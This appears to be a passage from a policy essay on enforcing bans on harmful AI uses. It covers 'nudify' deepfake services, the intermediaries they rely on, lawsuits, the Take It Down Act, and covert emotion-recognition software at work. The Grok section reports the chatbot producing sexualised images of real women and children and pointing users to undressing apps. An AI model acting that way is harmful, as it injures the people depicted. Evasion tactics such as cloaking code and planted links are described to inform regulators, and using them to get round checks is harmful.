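Most naval witnesses in Parliament agreed with Denman, though Commodore Hotham, who had led the Africa squadron, was sceptical. Mansfield's *Remarks on the African Squadron*, an 1851 defence of the patrols, cited a parliamentary committee's estimates of slave imports into Cuba and Brazil to support close blockade. Imports fell from 44,470 in 1840 to 17,350 in 1842, while the navy was destroying barracoons, and rose to 38,500 in 1843, after the legal advice. This timing is consistent with the raids having reduced imports, but Mansfield himself considered the committee's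 figures unreliable. Valdés was also closing the Havana markets in 1842, so the fall can't all be credited to the raids.

A close blockade could harm the captives held on shore. The *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1840* describes a three-month blockade of Ambriz, south of the Congo, that left 2,000 captives in the barracoons at "a ruinous cost to their owners". That expense gave the owners a reason to feed the captives less.

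If an AI regulator shut down the image service's servers, the operators could rent others as long as people still wanted the pictures, just as slave traders could rebuild a burned barracoon. The regulator would do better to also make the service hard to find and pay for.

### What an undressing service depends on

Real services much like the image service have operated openly for years. A customer uploads a photograph of a clothed person, usually a woman, and gets back a fake nude picture. Fortune (2023) reported that some of these "undressing" or "nudify" services charged $9.99 a month in December 2023. One had paid for promotion on YouTube and came first in search results for "nudify". Google said it was removing the ads that broke its rules.

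The services rely on many ordinary companies. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 undressing websites. Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and customers could sign in with a Google account on 53. Some took card payments through PayPal, Coinbase or other firms, directly or through an intermediary.

| Intermediary | What it can do | How a service gets round it |
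|---|---|---|
| App shop | Remove the app | Use a website, or offer the app elsewhere |
| Payment firm | Close the account | Hide behind another business, or take cryptocurrency |
| Web host | Shut down the site | Move to another host |
| Advertising network | Reject the adverts | Use vaguer wording and new accounts |
| Search engine | Remove or demote the site | Plant links on trusted websites |
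| Model library | Delete the model | Upload it to another library |

None of these steps would close a service whose operators were determined to keep it running, but together they could turn away most of its customers. If advertising networks, search engines, hosts and payment firms each turned away 30% of the remaining customers, 24% would be left (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

Payment processing may be the hardest thing for a banned service to replace. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam emails and traced the payments. A few banks processed the payments for 95% of the medicines, software and imitation luxury goods on offer, although the sellers used thousands of websites. An undressing service can register a new web address in minutes, but finding a bank to process its card payments takes longer.

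### How the services avoid removal

Undressing services disguise themselves, much as slavers did with false papers. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) describes a network that hid the nature of its business from payment firms and other companies that ban such material. When Bellingcat asked the online marketplace G2A about sellers connected with the network, G2A suspended them and said it would report them to the authorities.

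*(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's report for the research company Graphika, gives the fullest account of how the services advertise. It covers August 2025 to March 2026. Patane found four networks of Facebook pages running adverts for undressing services. The adverts avoided words like "undress" and promised "spicy" videos or offered to bring a picture "to life". Some of the linked websites contained code meant to hide them from automated checks.

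On X, about 45,000 accounts, very likely automated, posted more than 74,000 messages promoting one service. The accounts averaged fewer than two posts each, so suspending an account after it posts would achieve very little. The messages used only 16 templates, so X could search for their text instead.

The services also pay commission to people who send them customers. Some of these marketers appear to have planted advertisements on the websites of dozens of universities and government bodies, including Harvard Business School, because search engines tend to rank those sites highly. Others used an AI platform to write articles designed to appear near the top of Google's results. One service claimed to have paid its marketers $2.6 million, which Patane could not verify. A regulator that traced these commissions could identify many of the marketers, some of whom may live in countries where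 the law can reach them.

Search engines and social networks could do more without any new law. In a study reported by 404 Media, Google, Yahoo and Bing each listed at least one undressing tool in their first 20 results for three obvious search terms, and Bing's first result for every term was one. The researchers counted 410,592 online mentions of the tools between June 2020 and July 2025, more than 70% of them on X.

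Models banned from one library can also move to another. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment firms. Journalists later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on another library, Hugging Face. The ban probably still kept the models from some casual users who would not have known where else to look.

### Lawsuits and their results

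In August 2024 the city attorney of San Francisco sued the operators of 16 undressing websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, ten of the sites had shut down or become unavailable in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000.

The same month, Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI service to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. An analysis published that January had found about 90% of visits to CrushAI's sites came from those two platforms, so Meta had a great deal of power over the business. But the lawsuit did not end advertising for undressing tools on Meta's platforms. Indicator counted at least 9,156 adverts for 11 such tools from 10 September 2025, and more than 25,000 over the year.

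Indicator also found that ten leading undressing sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. This is disappointing, since the San Francisco closures and Meta's lawsuit became public in between, but traffic might have grown faster without them. Traffic may have fallen earlier, since the 16 sites in the San Francisco case averaged about 33 million visits a month in early 2024, but the two counts cover different sites and may have used different methods. Regulators should measure traffic to a fixed list of sites before and after they act, and also count visits to the new sites that customers move to.

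### Grok

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women and children to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothes. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, or roughly 270,000 a day. This is nearly three times the output assumed for the image service.

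Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn recount that Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, at first joined in by having Grok put his own head on a picture of someone in a bikini. After the press reported that users were making such images of children, he said that people who used Grok to make illegal material would "suffer consequences". Police have since arrested several users, in some cases after X reported them. People who appeared in the images sued xAI, and in July 2026 xAI sued one of its users.

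Governments pressured the company as well as the users. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation into X. By mid-January, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters found in February that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images.

X responded within weeks because it had a well-known name, paying advertisers and a business in most of the countries that complained. The image service has none of these. Some demand may also have moved to services like it. Patane found X users asking Grok which app had made an undressed picture or which was best, and Grok replying with names and links. One user asked this under a British government post about banning such services.

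### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which the US Congress passed in 2025, has required platforms since May 2026 to remove intimate images shared without the subject's consent. A covered platform must give people a way to report the images, including deepfakes, and must remove them and any copies within 48 hours, according to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). Victims can report a platform that misses the deadline to the Federal Trade Commission, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. In May the commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites.

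This helps a victim who finds a picture on a social network, but does little about the service that made the picture. The duty covers platforms that publish their users' material, so an undressing service that sends each picture privately to the customer has nothing on display to remove. Victims also have to find the pictures first, and by then other people may have saved copies.

The reports could still lead investigators to the services. If a platform recorded which tool's watermark or web address appeared with each picture, it could tell the authorities which tools were causing the most harm. Payment firms could then act against those services first.

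### The risk of removing too much

Intermediaries often find it cheaper to remove lawful material than to argue about it. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform that ignores a valid request can face penalties, but one that removes a lawful picture in good faith cannot be sued for it. In *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, Playboy asks for a signature, the picture's location, contact details and a short statement that the person pictured did not consent. Victims need a process this simple, but someone could also misuse it to remove an embarrassing news photograph.

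Payment firms can cause even wider damage. In July 2025, after campaigners complained to payment firms about some sexually violent games, the games site itch.io hid all its adult works from search, including lawful ones. Automated checks would also flag honest merchants. Suppose a payment firm has ten million merchants, 100 of which are undressing services. A program that catches 90% of those services and wrongly flags one honest merchant in a thousand would flag 90 services and about 10,000 honest merchants.

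A ban can be too broad. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick has no sympathy for Musk or the apps, but he thinks xAI is right because the law is so badly drafted that it covers far more than the apps it was meant to stop.

Forcing companies to search for illegal material could also weaken criminal cases. American police normally need a warrant to search someone's files, but a company can search its own platform voluntarily and report what it finds. If the government orders the search, a defendant can argue that the company was acting for the police and ask the court to exclude the evidence. In September 2025 the FTC settled with a major content platform that it accused of doing little to block child abuse material. Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (2025) warns that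 the settlement could let offenders go free for this reason.

American copyright law lets people contest a removal and sue anyone who knowingly makes a false claim. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain removals, hear complaints about them and suspend people who repeatedly send baseless reports. The Take It Down Act would be fairer with similar rules, as long as intimate pictures stayed offline during disputes.

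For undressing services, the best safeguard would be a short public list. A regulator or court would examine each service, publish its reasons and give the operator a quick appeal. Payment firms, hosts and app stores would then have to stop serving the businesses on the list, but they would not have to judge millions of other customers or read private files. The regulator would need to add new web addresses quickly, since a service could move to a new one the same day.

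### Banned uses with nothing to sell

None of this would affect the telemarketing company's emotion scores. The company doesn't advertise the scores, sell them or take payments for them, and its open-weight model was free. The agents can complain to the Danish authorities, but not through the European Commission's new complaint tool, which covers only systems that the AI Office supervises.

They could find out about the scores by using their right to request their personal data, as other workers have done successfully. In April 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam ordered the ride companies Uber and Ola to give drivers more information about automated decisions, including a score that Ola used to estimate how likely a driver was to commit fraud. A union had supported the drivers, who would have struggled to pay for the case alone.

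In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people affected by an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind it. An agent could therefore ask how the company decides who works late on Fridays. If the company answers that supervisors decide and only glance at a computer's suggestion, the agents could check by asking the supervisors.

Works councils, elected bodies that represent a company's employees, can ask about software before it is running. In Germany they have a legal say over technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance, and since 2021 employers have had to pay for an expert when the council needs to assess AI. Denmark's main employer and union federations have an agreement that generally requires six weeks' notice of new monitoring, but it doesn't cover every company, and a small telemarketer may not be covered.

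A company that breaks the ban will probably also hide the software from its works council. But it is much easier to prove that a company failed to announce a monitoring system than to prove that the system recognized emotions. The union only has to show that the software monitored workers and that nobody told them, not whether it measured irritation or fatigue.

### Buyers, auditors and public records

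The telemarketing company's clients may have more power over it than its workers do. When the company calls people on a client's behalf, it handles those people's personal data for the client, so EU privacy law gives the client a right to audit how the company handles it. The recordings of those calls also contain the agents' voices, so an auditor who asked for a list of every program that opens the recordings could find the emotion software even without looking for it.

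A large bank or insurer that cared about its reputation could also require all its call centres to declare what software they use, and end its contract with any that lied. Losing its biggest client could easily cost a call centre more than the highest fine it faces.

Public bodies leave more records than private companies, which makes bans such as the one on social scoring easier to enforce. They often have to publish their contracts, and journalists can request documents under freedom of information laws. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports and Wired published an analysis of a model that Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The city was unusually open and gave the journalists the model itself, while other authorities refused similar requests. The system predates the AI Act, and the Act's ban on social scoring may not cover it.

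Procurement records are less useful when an agency builds its own tool from an open-weight model, because there may be no contract to publish. A public register of the software that agencies use to make decisions about people would partly make up for this. It would depend on honest entries, but a false entry would at least be easier to punish than a failure to disclose anything.

### Which banned uses leave a trace

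The EU's bans differ in who might notice a violation. This table describes the usual case for each, though there are exceptions. Unlike the telemarketing company, for instance, a company that sells emotion software to employers would have customers.

| Banned use | Is there an outside customer? | Do the people affected know? | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation; exploiting vulnerabilities | Yes, often the victim | Often only after the harm | Tests of the product, complaints |
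| Fake intimate images | Yes | Often, once the pictures spread | Payments, adverts, hosts |
| Child sexual abuse material | Yes | Often not | Payments, sellers' customer lists |
| Face databases | Yes | Seldom | Organisations that buy searches |
| Social scoring | Seldom | They know the decision, but not the score | Appeals, public records |
| Predicting crime from personality | Sometimes a police force | Seldom | Contracts, court files |
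| Live face identification by police | Sometimes a police force | They may see the cameras | Contracts, defence lawyers |
| Emotion recognition at work or school | Seldom | Seldom | Access requests, unions, clients |
| Sorting people by race, religion and so on | Seldom | Seldom | Access requests, insiders |

If a banned service has customers, regulators should start with the companies that help the seller reach them. Undercover purchases would help too, since a service that sells to strangers will also sell to undercover investigators. When the people affected know that something happened to them, regulators should make it easy to complain and look for patterns in the complaints. Ten people refused by the same landlord may each put it down to bad luck, but an official who sees all ten complaints might suspect that the landlord is using AI to score applicants.

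Violations are hardest to detect when there is no customer and the victims don't know about them, as with the telemarketing company's scores or a shop that secretly sorts visitors by apparent religion. Regulators mostly have to rely on insiders and random inspections to find these. Inspectors could choose industries where the banned use would be most profitable, and compare what companies tell them with what workers say.

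Lawmakers could also put pressure on secret users by adapting Turnbull's proposal, which put the burden of proof on planters. They could require large employers to record the information behind each decision when they use software to assign shifts, rank workers or choose whom to dismiss. If an inspector asked why one worker had been on shift every Friday night for three months, the company would have to show the record or pay a modest fine.

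This would be reasonable for software that many employers already use and that already stores most of the information. It would be too much to ask of a café owner who writes the weekly rota on a whiteboard. It would also miss a manager who reads the emotion scores on his own screen and then fills in the roster by hand, because the official record would contain only his decisions.
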